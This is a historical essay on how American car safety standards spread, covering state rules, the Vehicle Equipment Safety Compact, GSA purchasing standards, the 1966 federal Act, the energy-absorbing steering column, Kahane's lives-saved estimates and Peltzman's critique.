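One state's equipment rule often changed cars in other states too, because most manufacturers that sold across state lines complied with it everywhere, according to *Texas Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission* (1978), a Texas Sunset Advisory Commission staff report on whether Texas should stay in the VESC.

Whether one state's requirement changes the cars sold in other states depends on the price of the part and the cost of maintaining two versions of the car. Suppose a company sells a million cars a year, a tenth of them in a state that requires a new part. If the part costs $1, fitting it to the other 900,000 cars costs $900,000, which may well be less than the cost of maintaining a separate version for one state. If the part costs $50, fitting it to those cars costs $45 million, and a separate version looks much better.

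A belt anchorage, a strengthened point in the car's floor, was close to the ideal case because it cost little and the factory had to build it in. Belts fit the argument less well. Automotive Fleet put their cost to the industry at $75 million a year, or roughly $11 a car, and a dealer in Wisconsin could bolt them in after the car left the factory. The companies could have kept supplying belts only where the law required them. They probably gave this up because the list of states kept growing and because, once every company fitted belts, they could all charge for them without losing customers to each other.

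A body designed to protect people in a crash is at the other extreme. No dealer can add one, and a special version for one state would need its own tooling. If a legislature had required it, the companies would have had to redesign every car they made or stop selling in the state, and voters who could not buy a new car would have blamed the legislature. The law would also have been harder to enforce, because anyone can see whether a car has belts, but it takes a crash test to find out whether its body protects people.

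Speno also tried to regulate tires. His bill passed the New York Senate and then died, and the major tire makers agreed on uniform tests of their own. Automotive Fleet's *Report from the Editor* called the agreement "a noble gesture" that did not address the source of customers' confusion, the use of terms such as "premium" and "first-line" that nobody had defined.

### How the VESC made a rule

The VESC was supposed to let states act together on rules that no single legislature could write well. Congress consented in 1958, and the Western Governors' Conference and the Council of State Governments then sponsored a model agreement, drafted in 1961. New York became the first state to adopt it in 1962. Commissioners were meeting by 1964, but the commission did not start work until 1965.

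The agreement's stated purpose was to shorten the time between the development of a sound safety feature and its use in cars. The text in NC General Statutes' *Vehicle Equipment Safety Compact* sets out the procedure:

1. The commission studied a piece of equipment and published a report. Without a report it could go no further.
2. At least 60 days later, it held a hearing.
3. It voted on a rule. Each state had one vote, and a rule needed a majority of all the members, including those who stayed away.
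4. It sent the rule to the motor vehicle agency of each member state, which had six months to adopt it. Only then did the rule have the force of law in that state.

A rule could stall at any of these points. The VESC had 42 members in 1978, so a rule needed 22 votes, and an absent commissioner in effect voted against it. An agency could decline to adopt a rule if it held its own hearing and found that public safety required something different. A state could also require its legislature to approve every rule. North Carolina, for example, required an act of its General Assembly for each one. Many state legislatures then met only every second year, so adoption could take two years instead of six months.

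On paper, the commission was more independent of the industry than SAE was. The agreement barred commissioners, staff and contractors from having a financial interest in making or selling vehicles, and it allowed donations only from governments. But the commission had to give "due regard" to standards recommended by professional and technical associations, which for cars mostly meant SAE. Nader told Ribicoff that the Automotive Safety Foundation, which carmakers supported, had paid to promote the commission through the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators. That association was the state officials' organization, and it housed the commission in its Washington office. The carmakers evidently did not fear the commission much, since by 1966 they wanted federal standards to pass through it.

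### What the VESC could afford

Member states paid for the commission, splitting a third of its budget equally and the rest in proportion to the number of vehicles they registered. Texas, the third-largest contributor, paid $3,420 in 1966. If there were 40 members and Texas had 6 percent of their vehicles, it paid just under 5 percent of the budget, so the total was about $70,000. The Public Health Service was giving Cornell's crash injury project more than four times as much each year.

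The commission could collect and analyze other people's research, but it could pay for tests only if a government agency supplied the money separately. When Texas reviewed the commission in 1978, it had two permanent staff positions.

Between 1964 and 1970 it issued five recommendations, on new tires, retreaded tires, brake linings, safety glass, and towing equipment. Only the one on safety glass had much bearing on what happens to occupants in a crash. None dealt with door latches, seats, dashboards or steering columns, although the American College of Surgeons had named most of these in 1955. The agreement defined equipment as any part of a vehicle that affected safety. This definition was broad enough to cover a steering column, but it was an awkward basis for a rule on how all the parts should work together.

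The states were slow to adopt even these rules. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission surveyed 29 member states and found that only Oklahoma, Maryland and New Jersey had adopted all five. Twenty had adopted none, including Texas, whose commissioner had been the VESC's vice chairman for three years. But the states may have been more willing than this record suggests, because federal standards were replacing state ones during most of the period. Schneider (1972) pointed out in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a federal reply to tire makers about the VESC's first rule, that a state rule on the same aspect of performance had to be identical to the federal standard. A state also had little reason to pass a rule that Oklahoma had already passed if manufacturers then followed it in every state.

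The commission continued after Congress passed *Public Law 89-563* (1966), which required the Secretary of Commerce to consult it when setting federal standards. Kenneth Roberts served as its counsel until 1972. From 1970, seven states stopped taking part, though three returned in 1973. Some left because they thought larger organizations could do the same work, and others because their legislatures would not pay. In 1979 the commission and Maryland challenged a federal rule on vehicle identification numbers, but the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected all their arguments in *Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1979). The commission has not met since 1983 because of long-standing funding problems, according to the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission's *VESC Standards*.

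### New York's safety car

New York came closest to treating the car as a whole. It commissioned a study of whether engineers could design a safe car suitable for limited mass production. The team included the research division of Fairchild Hiller, an aircraft company. John Moore, the former head of Cornell's crash injury project, presented the study's early results to SAE in June 1966.

Moore (1966), in *Feasibility study of New York State safety car program*, reported that a safety car was feasible. It would withstand a 50 mph crash into a barrier, a 50 mph impact from behind and a rollover at 70 mph, and would cut moderate to fatal injuries by at least half compared with existing cars. These were estimates for a design on paper, and the team had not finished studying its cost.

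The barrier target shows why this could not be a list of parts. An occupant slowing from 50 mph at a constant 20 g, the force the surgeons wanted restraints to withstand, needs about 1.3 meters to stop, nearly three times the distance needed at 30 mph. That distance protects him only if the seat and belt hold, the doors stay shut and the steering shaft does not move toward him, so a rule for any one of these parts would leave his safety dependent on the others.

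Testing the design required building cars and crashing them. In February 1966, Speno and two other New York legislators asked the federal government for $3.6 million to build six to twelve prototypes, according to Aviation Week (1966). New York could have raised that much itself, at about 20 cents for each of its roughly 18 million residents. But the knowledge would have benefited every state, and New York had no way to charge the others for it. The New York State Department of Motor Vehicles' pamphlet *The New York State Safety Car* describes a four-passenger "Safety Sedan" and says there was no immediate plan to build one, mainly because of the cost. The department hoped that manufacturers would use the information. By December 1967, the federal highway bureau was asking 34 firms to bid on a safety car program, according to Aviation Week (1967).

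### California's exhaust controls

California showed that a state could force carmakers to do more than install seat belts. A 1960 state law created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board and made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once the board had approved at least two devices. The board approved four in 1964, all from companies outside the car industry, and the requirement took effect with the 1966 models. The carmakers, who had said they would not be ready before 1967, met the earlier date with their own systems.

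The law worked because the carmakers were no longer the only ones who could determine what was possible. A public body tested the devices, and outside suppliers had an incentive to invent them. The carmakers' joint research had not produced the same urgency, and according to Time, the Justice Department suspected them of using it to suppress such devices.

California had advantages in controlling exhaust that would not all have carried over to crash protection. It was a very large car market, and its smog was notorious. Outside companies could also build exhaust devices, as they could seat belts. A similar law might have worked for steering columns if a supplier had developed a safer one and a state had tested it. But no supplier could fit a safer body to an existing car, so a state would still have needed the manufacturers' cooperation to change the car's whole structure.

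California's success was also limited to cars sold in the state. The exhaust systems were expensive enough that carmakers built special versions for California, and cars in the rest of the country went without them until federal standards took effect with the 1968 models. Carmakers would be expected to limit a costly part to the state that required it, and the fact that they did is the best evidence for the divided-jurisdiction explanation.

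### Fifty standards

In 1966 President Johnson warned a delegation of governors, whose support he wanted, that the alternative to federal standards was fifty different state ones. Their spokesman, Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, told reporters afterward that it was difficult "to see where the states could set these new car standards." George Romney, the governor of Michigan and former president of American Motors, disagreed. He wanted the states to have a major role in devising the standards and the final say in enforcing them.

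Carmakers had worried about conflicting state rules long before Johnson did, but according to Albaum, their early campaign for national regulation faded when state laws became more alike. By 1962 the AMA was using the argument for a different purpose, telling Congress that any federal seat belt standard that departed from SAE's "would create confusion." In 1966 both sides wanted uniformity but disagreed about whether Washington or the VESC should provide it.

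There is little evidence that conflicting state rules had been a serious problem for crash protection. The belt laws took effect on different dates, but they required much the same thing, so one design could satisfy all of them. Most states had no rules on crash protection. Johnson predicted fifty standards if the states began to regulate car design seriously, and Hansen doubted whether they could.

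### Money and will

State laws on simpler matters often failed because states enforced them poorly. *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976) reports that in 1962, 27 states had laws against substandard brake fluid, but only ten had laws considered effective. Congress passed a federal law that year. Motorists can't tell good brake fluid from bad by looking, so a ban is of little use without a laboratory to test the fluid. *Portraits in Oversight* (Levin Center, 2022) adds that state vehicle laws were often poorly drafted and outdated, and that more than half the states had no inspection law.

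The states could have afforded testing. Stapp's crash program for the Air Force had cost less than half what the VESC probably spent in 1966. The VESC agreement also let governments pool money for research. If 40 states had added $10,000 a year each, the commission would have had $400,000 a year for tests. Pooling money was harder with fifty governments, because each could hope that the others would pay, but it was still possible.

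Many state officials did not want to regulate vehicle safety. The Levin Center reports that states had accepted the industry's view that drivers and roads caused accidents. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators opposed Roberts's bill on government cars, warning that it would "create stagnation among automotive engineers and designers." In 1965 Congress said each state should have a federally approved safety program after 1967, covering vehicles as well as drivers and roads. The House had wanted to withhold highway money from states without one, but the final law dropped that penalty. Ribicoff said this left little more than "a pious statement."

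New York and California were more willing to act than most states, but even they chose measures that cost the state little. Car buyers paid for the belts and the exhaust systems. A crash laboratory would have needed public money every year, and the state that paid for it would have had to persuade its taxpayers that the safety of Detroit's cars was their responsibility.

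## Federal car purchasing from 1964 to 1966

The federal government bought cars, so it could demand safer ones without regulating anyone. By August 1962 the Commerce Department had required seat belts that met GSA specifications in its own vehicles for over a year. It told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that these belts had prevented death or serious injury in several major collisions, although its fleet had had too few accidents to support a statistical conclusion. Kenneth Roberts wanted every federal car to have much more safety equipment than seat belts.

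### The purchasing law

While Congress was considering Roberts's bill, the GSA pointed out that a 1949 act already let it write specifications for what it bought. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the GSA had used this power only to order equipment that manufacturers already offered. Roberts wanted Congress to require the GSA to use the power.

Congress did not enact the bill until five years after the House first passed it in 1959. Nader blamed the carmakers for blocking it in the Senate, and they did testify against it. But the bill passed as part of a trade over medical care for fishermen, which suggests that many senators did not care much about it either way.

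*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked "such reasonable passenger safety devices" as the head of the GSA required. The GSA had one year to publish its first standards, and the ban would begin one year and ninety days after publication. Any later change to the standards would take effect after the same delay. The law covered all three branches of government and the District of Columbia, but exempted vehicles for combat and military field training. It placed no duty on manufacturers, who could still sell cars without the devices to other buyers or decline to sell to the government.

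The General Services Administration published a draft in January 1965 and the final standards on June 30, two months before its deadline. The official catalogue entry for *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) says the standards took effect on September 28, 1966, one year and ninety days after publication. They therefore first applied to 1967 models, and only to those built on or after that date. Other accounts differ. *Time* wrote of 1966 cars, and a German-language motoring article in the archive Zwischengas gives January 1, 1967.

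President Johnson had signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a stronger law that covered all new cars, nineteen days earlier. The purchasing law stayed in force, but it had not yet kept any car out of the federal fleet when Congress passed the Act. Any effect it had on cars before then came from manufacturers preparing for it.

### What the 17 standards covered

Seven of the 17 standards concerned crash protection: belt anchorages, padding, recessed instruments, steering, door latches, seats and safety glass. Eight were meant to help drivers avoid crashes and covered hazard flashers, dual brakes, the order of gears on automatic transmissions, windshield wipers, glare, tires, backup lights and outside mirrors. A standard bumper height mainly limited damage to the cars themselves. Exhaust control had nothing to do with crashes, and the GSA could probably include it only because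 the agency relied on the 1949 act as well as the new one.

The draft, printed in the Federal Register (1965) on January 26, shows how much the GSA initially asked for on the seven crash-protection items.

| Item | Main requirement in the January 1965 draft |
|---|---|
| Belt anchorages | Each lap belt anchorage holds 2,500 pounds, and each shoulder belt anchorage 1,500 |
| Padded dashboard and visors | Energy-absorbing padding, with no test |
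| Recessed instruments | Knobs that a belted person's head is likely to hit give way at 40 pounds or less |
| Steering wheel and column | A 75-pound torso-shaped weight hitting the wheel at 15 mph meets no more than 2,500 pounds of force; the column moves back no more than 8 inches in a 30 mph barrier crash |
| Door latches | A closed latch holds 2,500 pounds lengthwise and 1,700 pounds sideways |
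| Seats | The mounting holds 20 times the seat's own weight, and the seat back resists 4,250 inch-pounds per passenger |
| Safety glass | An industry code from 1950 |

Some of the GSA's standards were an advance. The SAE practice on anchorages had covered lap belts, and the GSA added a third anchorage in the front seats for a shoulder belt, which would keep the head and chest from swinging forward. The steering standard also addressed the danger in Larsen's suit against GM, that a crash could drive the steering column back at the driver.

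The draft would have given less protection in a crash like Larsen's than a reader might expect from its numbers. A force of 2,500 pounds decelerates a 75-pound weight at 33 g, which stops it from 15 mph in 2.7 inches. An unbelted driver in a 30 mph crash could hit the wheel at nearly 30 mph, and would need almost 11 inches to stop at the same rate. The column could also move 8 inches toward him and still pass.

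The seat standard was weaker still. The seat's mounting had to withstand 20 times the seat's weight, but the seat back had to withstand only 4,250 inch-pounds. A passenger whose upper body weighs 100 pounds, centered 14 inches above the hinge, exerts about that much at 3 g, so the seat back could collapse in a moderate impact from behind.

The draft standards were also uneven. A hazard flasher switch had to survive 10,000 cycles of use, but no test checked whether dashboard padding absorbed any energy. The instrument standard covered only people wearing belts, but the anchorage standard did not require belts. Ten of the 17 drafts cited an SAE document for a test, a definition or a measuring dummy, so the GSA was often choosing which of the industry's own procedures to make a condition of sale.

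Only the steering standard required crashing a complete car, and that test measured only how far the column moved. A door could fly open in the crash without violating any standard, because the GSA tested latches separately. The GSA could have put a dummy in the car and limited the forces on its head and chest, which would have tested the belts, seats, doors and steering together.

### From the draft to the final list

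In its notice, the GSA said it had consulted the car industry, technical societies, trade associations, the medical profession and government agencies, and it allowed thirty days for comments. In Nader's account, which the Federal Highway Administration summarizes, the GSA began sincerely and formed two advisory committees, one of federal agencies and one of industry representatives. The industry representatives argued for limiting the standards to "proven" safety options already on sale. GSA staff expected the final standards to be much tougher than the draft, but Nader said they were weaker.

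The final list has the same 17 headings as the draft, in the same order, so the carmakers did not get any item removed. If they weakened the standards, they did so in the detailed requirements. The best clue is the steering standard, which took up two short clauses in the draft, whereas the catalogue lists the General Services Administration's *Impact absorbing steering wheel and column displacement for automotive vehicles* (1965) as three illustrated pages. The extra length could have made the test more precise or added exceptions. In 1966 Time reported that Ford's rigid steering shaft met the GSA standard because it was recessed below the rim of the wheel. The draft made no allowance for a recessed shaft. Either the GSA had since accepted recessing as a substitute, which would be a concession, or the recess helped Ford's wheel pass the force test.

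Time also wrote that the AMA had gotten the list softened, but that the government still insisted on better steering columns, padding and door latches. This only partly supports Nader, because the article appeared after his book and may have relied on it.

In February 1966 Nader told Ribicoff's subcommittee that the GSA's first-year work was "more a ratification of existing vehicle levels." That description fits several of the 17 items. Belt anchorages, for example, had been in all the major manufacturers' cars since the 1962 models, and according to the German-language article, its readers would take some of the items for granted. The description does not fit dual brakes. American Motors already fitted them to every car, but GM did not and had to change its brakes to sell the government a 1967 Chevrolet.

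The General Services Administration's *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966* (1966) mentions no dispute. It records that the agency expanded the 17 standards to 26 for 1968 models, and that six nationally recognized safety authorities advised it. That fiscal year began the day after the first standards came out, so the six probably arrived too late to influence them. According to Time, the additions the agency was planning in early 1966 included headrests, side lights and stronger padding. Outside advice may have made the second list more ambitious, but Nader's book and the Senate hearings may have done so too.

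The GSA issued a revised rule on July 15, 1966 (Federal Register, 1966). The rule could not apply until a year and ninety days later, on October 13, 1967, when the 1968 models were already on sale.

### How a small buyer can move a market

By 1966 the GSA was buying about 60,000 cars a year, according to Time, six times the number of vehicles it had reported in 1959. Many must have gone to other agencies, because the GSA's own motor pools held only 47,857 vehicles. Americans were buying roughly nine million new cars a year, so the GSA bought about one in 150.

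Federal sales alone were too small to justify changing every car. At $1,500 each, the government's 60,000 cars brought the industry $90 million a year. Time put the average price of the safety items that carmakers extended to all their models at $60 a car, or $540 million a year for nine million cars. If carmakers could not have charged private customers for the equipment, they would have done better to give up the government's business.

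Carmakers could charge the government for safety equipment, and even a small order can have a large effect if a part is expensive to design but cheap to make. Suppose a new steering column costs $20 million in design and tooling. A company that put it only in the 20,000 cars it sold to the government would have to recover $1,000 per car. If it put the column in four million cars, it would have to recover only $5 per car. Once the company has decided to keep the government as a customer, it has a strong reason to use the part in all its cars.

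A public list also eased Representative Bennett's worry about a company adding safety equipment when its competitors did not. Every company that wanted federal orders had to engineer the same items by the same date. Each could raise its prices with some confidence that the others would too, without an agreement that might break antitrust law.

Companies could also infer from the list what Congress might soon require. Automotive Fleet's *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, an editorial from the period, predicted that the GSA's levels would "tend to become minimum requirements" and a base for legislation. The first compulsory federal standards did draw on the GSA's. A company that expected this would have been preparing for rules on every car it sold, and the 60,000 federal cars would have mattered mainly as a warning of those rules.

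### What reached private buyers

Carmakers made about half a dozen of the GSA's items standard on all their models. Time's *The Safety Lines*, from September 1966, lists dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, four-way flashers and extra padding as standard on almost all 1967 cars. The columns and padding protect people in a crash without the driver having to do anything.

In February 1966 GM announced the dual brakes and the steering column, which telescoped on impact. In *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column*, Skeels (1966) told a crash conference that November that the column was standard on all 1967 GM cars and on several competitors' cars. American Motors bought it from GM. *Time* first reported that Ford would have its own version, but later that Ford planned to keep its rigid shaft for the time being. The GSA standard evidently did not force every carmaker to adopt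 a collapsing column, so GM did more than it needed to for federal orders.

On February 2, 1966, Howard Pyle told Abraham Ribicoff he thought Congress did not need to pass another law on car design because the GSA's standards were already changing all cars. "Well, it hasn't," Ribicoff replied, and asked whether the industry would have gone along with items on the list if his subcommittee had not called it to testify.

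The dates do not settle why GM adopted the steering column, because the GSA published its final standards on June 30, 1965, only thirteen days before GM's top executives testified. GM announced the column in February 1966 for cars on sale that fall, so it had probably been in development for at least a year, since before both Nader's book and the July hearing. Those events could still have influenced GM's decision to make it standard on every model.

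Exhaust control is a better test, because it was on the GSA's list but was not a subject of the safety hearings. Federal cars needed it from September 1966, but private buyers outside California did not get it until federal emission standards took effect with the 1968 models, so the list alone did not spread it. Carmakers already built a version with exhaust controls for California, so they could supply the government without changing anyone else's car. They had no such second version for steering columns or brakes, which senators and reporters were also asking about. Both the lack of a second version and the public attention gave carmakers a reason to put the safety items on every car, so Pyle and Ribicoff may each have been partly right.

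### When sellers stop bidding

The government's power as a customer depended on companies wanting its business. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, reported that they had come to want it less. Federal law had capped the price of a government sedan at $1,500 for ten years. The average price the GSA paid had risen in three years from $1,383 to the cap, while dealers were paying more than $1,900 for cars of the same size.

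When the GSA asked for bids on 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors responded, though the agency usually got three or four bids. Ribicoff suspected "an unpublicized boycott" by Ford, GM and Chrysler. Walberg, who wrote for a trade magazine and took the manufacturers' side, thought the government's price cap was enough to explain the missing bids, and the figures support him. A company that could sell the same car to a dealer gave up at least $400 by selling it to the government. The GSA considered buying compacts, but these cost dealers only about $100 less, so the cap would still have been well below the market price.

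Safety equipment was only part of the problem. By 1968 federal standards applied to private cars too, so the equipment raised prices for everyone. But the price cap would have made it very hard for the GSA to demand anything beyond those standards, because a buyer that wants better equipment than other customers has to be able to pay more than they do. The items that spread to private cars in 1967 would have cost the government $60 a car, or $3.6 million a year for 60,000 cars. That total was small for a federal program, but $60 was more than half of the $117 by which the average price had risen in three years.

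In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged the GSA to resume setting higher standards for federal cars than those required of all cars. It also wanted the GSA to use grades and labels, which it considered part of the "commercial standards" that Congress had authorized in 1964. With a single minimum, buyers know only that a car has passed, whereas grades would have let manufacturers compete to do better. The Board recommended that the Department of Transportation work with the GSA on these standards, draw on experience with the federal cars when raising the requirements for all cars, and consider putting the same grades on private cars.

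The government's fleet was well suited to such a trial because the government could record both injuries and mileage for each model, figures that nobody had published for private cars. If each of the GSA's 47,857 pool vehicles covered 10,000 miles a year, they would have been involved in about 27 deaths and 1,000 disabling injuries annually at the national rates of the mid-1960s. That is too few deaths to compare models, but perhaps enough injuries. The GSA had already started on part of the task in fiscal 1966, when it led a group of federal agencies working on better accident reports.

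As of 2026, Roberts's rule is still in force as *Title 40, §17102* of the U.S. Code, which bars the government from buying a vehicle without the safety devices that the GSA requires.

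## Studies of cars before and after compulsory standards

From January 1, 1968, no company could legally sell a new car in the United States that failed any of the first federal safety standards. If protective parts had spread slowly because nobody could compel carmakers to fit them, they should have spread faster after that date. The protective steering column is a good test of this because engineers had a working design before the law required one, and a government statistician later estimated how many drivers it saved.

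### What the 1966 Act required

The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue performance standards that were practicable, met a need for safety and set objective criteria. Companies certified their own cars. The government could then test them and ask a court to stop the sale of any that failed. A company that found a safety defect had to notify owners and the government but did not have to repair the car. No state could keep a different rule on any aspect of performance that a federal standard covered.

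Each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, capped at $400,000 for a related series. The cap made the fine almost irrelevant to a large company. A carmaker that left a $10 part out of a million cars would have saved $10 million and paid at most $400,000. The publicity and the loss of the right to sell a model were much bigger threats. The Senate voted down an amendment by Vance Hartke of Indiana that would have added criminal penalties for willful violations.

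### Where the first standards came from

Congress wanted the first standards by the end of January 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the Act. The agency had to base them on existing standards, as its acting director explained in *Testimony of Robert Brenner* (Brenner, 1969). *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements for New Automobiles* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traces the origins of the first 22. Sixteen drew at least partly on the GSA's rules for government cars. Two came from SAE, and one each came from the American Standards Association, the Commerce Department's belt regulations and the industry's existing practice. The remaining one, on wheel nuts and discs, had no research behind it.

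At least five of the 22 standards matched what companies were already doing, including those on door latches, windshield wipers and safety glass. The seat standard was even weaker than the GSA's first draft. It required a seat back to resist 3,300 inch-pounds per passenger instead of 4,250, and the government kept the lower figure for more than half a century.

The industry came to like nearly all of these rules. Arch Doty, who rated its attitudes for Bunch and Kubacki, listed only the nuts-and-discs standard as irrational. He monitored the standards for the carmakers' trade association until February 1977, and his ratings are more favorable to the standards than the companies' statements at the time. In January 1967 Ford told the government that manufacturers could not meet many of the standards in the time allowed. The industry also sued over the first version of the interior padding standard.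 The government replaced it with one that the two sides worked out together, so the companies still had a good deal of influence over standards they could no longer ignore.

### The energy-absorbing steering column

The danger from steering columns was well documented by the early 1960s. John Moore of Cornell testified to Congress about it in 1956. By 1962 Cornell's files covered 19,300 injured occupants of recent cars, and the steering assembly had caused 133 of the 759 deaths among them, more than anything except ejection. A Michigan study of 78 driver deaths between 1961 and 1965 attributed 24 to the steering assembly, and in 18 of those the crash had pushed the column back toward the driver. *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Passenger Car Steering Assemblies* (Kahane, 1981) collects these findings and traces the column from design to use on the road.

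GM's steering gear division started work on a collapsible steering column in 1959. Its first design, an aluminum tube that turned inside out as it collapsed, did badly in tests. The next had a slotted section that folded like a paper lantern, but it could not collapse far enough. The production version used a metal mesh that folded in five places and gave 8.25 inches of travel. A bracket let the column move forward when the driver hit it, but stopped it from moving back toward him when the front of the car crumpled.

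In December 1965 SAE published a test for such columns, in which a dummy torso hits the steering wheel, but the test set no limit on the force. The GSA's draft rule had set one eleven months earlier. In July 1966 the GSA issued a revised rule that let the column move back only 5 inches in a barrier crash, down from 8 in the draft. The new federal agency copied the GSA's rule almost word for word and split it into Standard 203, which limits the force, and Standard 204, which limits the backward movement.

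All American-built GM, Chrysler and American Motors cars had energy-absorbing columns in the 1967 model year, before either standard took effect. Ford had only a padded hub, which did not meet the standards. Every 1968 car appears to have met them. The standards' clearest direct effect was on Ford and some importers, about a year after their competitors had installed the columns. GM had needed more than seven years to develop the column, and no law required it to do so. But the GSA and Congress were both pressing for safer cars, so the decision by GM, Chrysler and American Motors to install the columns early was not wholly voluntary.

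The steering wheel is better evidence for the enforcement explanation. Around the same time, manufacturers began fitting wheels with padded hubs and stronger spokes, and removing the metal horn rings that cut people's faces. The standards did not strictly require these changes, which added an average of 33 cents to the cost of a car. Kahane found that they had substantially reduced head and arm injuries, yet some sporty models kept a small hub and thin metal spokes for the sake of their looks. In the same years, the same companies fitted the compulsory column to every car but left the optional wheel off some, and cost can hardly explain the difference.

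### What the column did for drivers

Kahane used federal records of fatal crashes from 1975 to 1979 to compare deaths in 1966 and 1968 cars, leaving out the mixed 1967 models. A steering column can protect only the driver, and mainly in a frontal crash, so he measured driver deaths in frontal crashes against passenger deaths in frontal crashes, and against driver deaths in side and rear impacts. For example, if frontal crashes killed 200 drivers for every 100 passengers in the older cars and 176 for every 100 in the newer ones, he would credit the column with a 12 percent reduction.

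His estimate was 12 percent, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 15.5 percent. If every car had met the standards in 1978, about 1,300 fewer drivers would have died that year than if none had. The equipment cost $10.46 over a car's life, including extra fuel. At roughly ten million new cars a year, that comes to about $80,000 for each death prevented, not counting the injuries prevented. An extra $10 is a weak reason for leaving out a part that saved this many people, though buyers might have objected to paying hundreds of dollars more.

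The comparison is imperfect because the 1966 cars were older when they crashed, and older cars may have different drivers. Kahane spent much of his study removing such biases, and his different sources agreed fairly well. Three studies in the early 1970s had reported that the column did not work on the road, and they were partly right. In about half the crashes in which a driver hit the steering assembly hard, the column failed to compress properly. It tended to jam when the force came at an angle. Standard 203 tested it with a nearly straight push, so a column could pass and still jam in many real crashes.

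In 1970 the government proposed to raise the test speed from 15 to 20 mph and cut the permitted force from 2,500 pounds to 1,200. Under the new test, a torso would have needed about 10 inches to stop instead of 2.7, but GM's mesh column could collapse by only 8.25 inches. Bunch and Kubacki report that every manufacturer objected, mostly on the ground that no data showed a need for the change. The government dropped the proposal. A longer column would not have fixed the jamming, because the new test would still have pushed the column nearly straight.

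### How to count 613,501 lives

The federal agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, eventually evaluated almost every safety device it had required. Kahane (2015) combined the results in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* and estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The average vehicle in use in 2012 carried a 56 percent lower risk of death than the average vehicle in 1960, for the same driving on the same roads.

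Nobody can observe these saved lives directly, so they must be calculated from the deaths that did occur. If a device prevents a fraction *e* of the deaths that would otherwise occur, then *N* deaths among people who had it imply *N*/(1 − *e*) deaths without it. Lap-and-shoulder belts prevent about 45 percent of deaths in cars, so 100 deaths among belted people imply about 182 without belts, which means the belts saved about 82 people.

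For a car with several safety devices, Kahane calculates the effect of removing them one at a time, starting with the newest. His example uses 381 belted drivers of cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns who died in frontal crashes with other vehicles.

| Device removed | Share of deaths it prevents | Deaths after removal | Lives credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
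| Lap-and-shoulder belt | 42% | 879 | 369 |
| Energy-absorbing column | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

The order in which Kahane removed the devices affects each device's share of the 619, but not the total. If he had removed the column first, he would have credited it with only 52 lives instead of 121. His figure of almost 80,000 lives saved by steering columns since 1960 therefore depends partly on the order he chose.

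The total also includes much more than the effects of the Act. Kahane used a car with 1955 technology as the baseline. He counted lap belts that people bought in 1960, door locks that companies improved before the government required them, and later devices that no standard ever required. Some of the voluntary improvements followed the crash test results that NHTSA began to publish for individual models in 1979. Those results let buyers compare cars, which they could not do in 1956, so the improvements that followed are evidence for the weak-data explanation as much as for enforcement.

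A simple comparison of death rates would have been far more misleading. Deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012, but Kahane attributes only about half of this to improvements in vehicles. By 1975 these improvements had cut the average risk by less than 10 percent, because millions of older cars were still on the road in the first decade after the Act. Most of the improvement between 1965 and 1975 came from baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years, the opening of more interstate highways, and the national speed limit of 55 mph brought in during the energy crisis.

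### Belts that people did not wear

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half the total. Front lap belts were standard in American cars before the Act, but for years many people did not use them. All vehicle technology together saved between 4,000 and 5,000 lives a year from 1978 to 1984, and the annual number rose to 11,292 by 1988. The rise reflected new state laws requiring people to wear belts, rather than a sudden improvement in cars. New York's law was the first, in 1984, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*.

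A belt that cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent reduces deaths by only 6 percent if one person in seven wears it, but by 39 percent if six in seven do. A belt law saves nobody in a car without belts. The effects of the design rule and the law on use therefore multiply, and the reduction in deaths cannot be divided between them.

The federal government also deserves some credit for the state laws. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered carmakers to start installing airbags or belts that fastened automatically. She promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws that met federal conditions. This gave carmakers, who disliked the requirement, a strong financial reason to lobby state legislatures for belt laws.

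### Peltzman's drivers

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes this as the result he put forward most confidently. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he thought it plausible that the standards had made accidents less harmful than market forces would have, and that drivers had responded by taking more risks.

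The argument applies ordinary economics to driving. A driver who goes faster saves time but accepts a higher chance of injury. If a new car makes injuries less severe, he has less reason to drive slowly, so he drives faster and crashes more often. The extra crashes cancel out the gain in protection. Pedestrians and motorcyclists suffer most, because they face the extra crashes without the new car's protection.

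Peltzman estimated how the death rate varied with income, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers and other factors between 1947 and 1965. He used the result to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without regulation. Total deaths were about as high as predicted, but there were fewer deaths than predicted among occupants and more among everyone else.

This test could easily have missed a real benefit. Kahane later estimated that vehicle technology prevented 2 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1968 and 5 percent in 1972. Occupant deaths changed by similar amounts from year to year, rising 4 percent from 1967 to 1968 and falling 6 percent from 1969 to 1970, so a small error in Peltzman's prediction could hide the whole effect.

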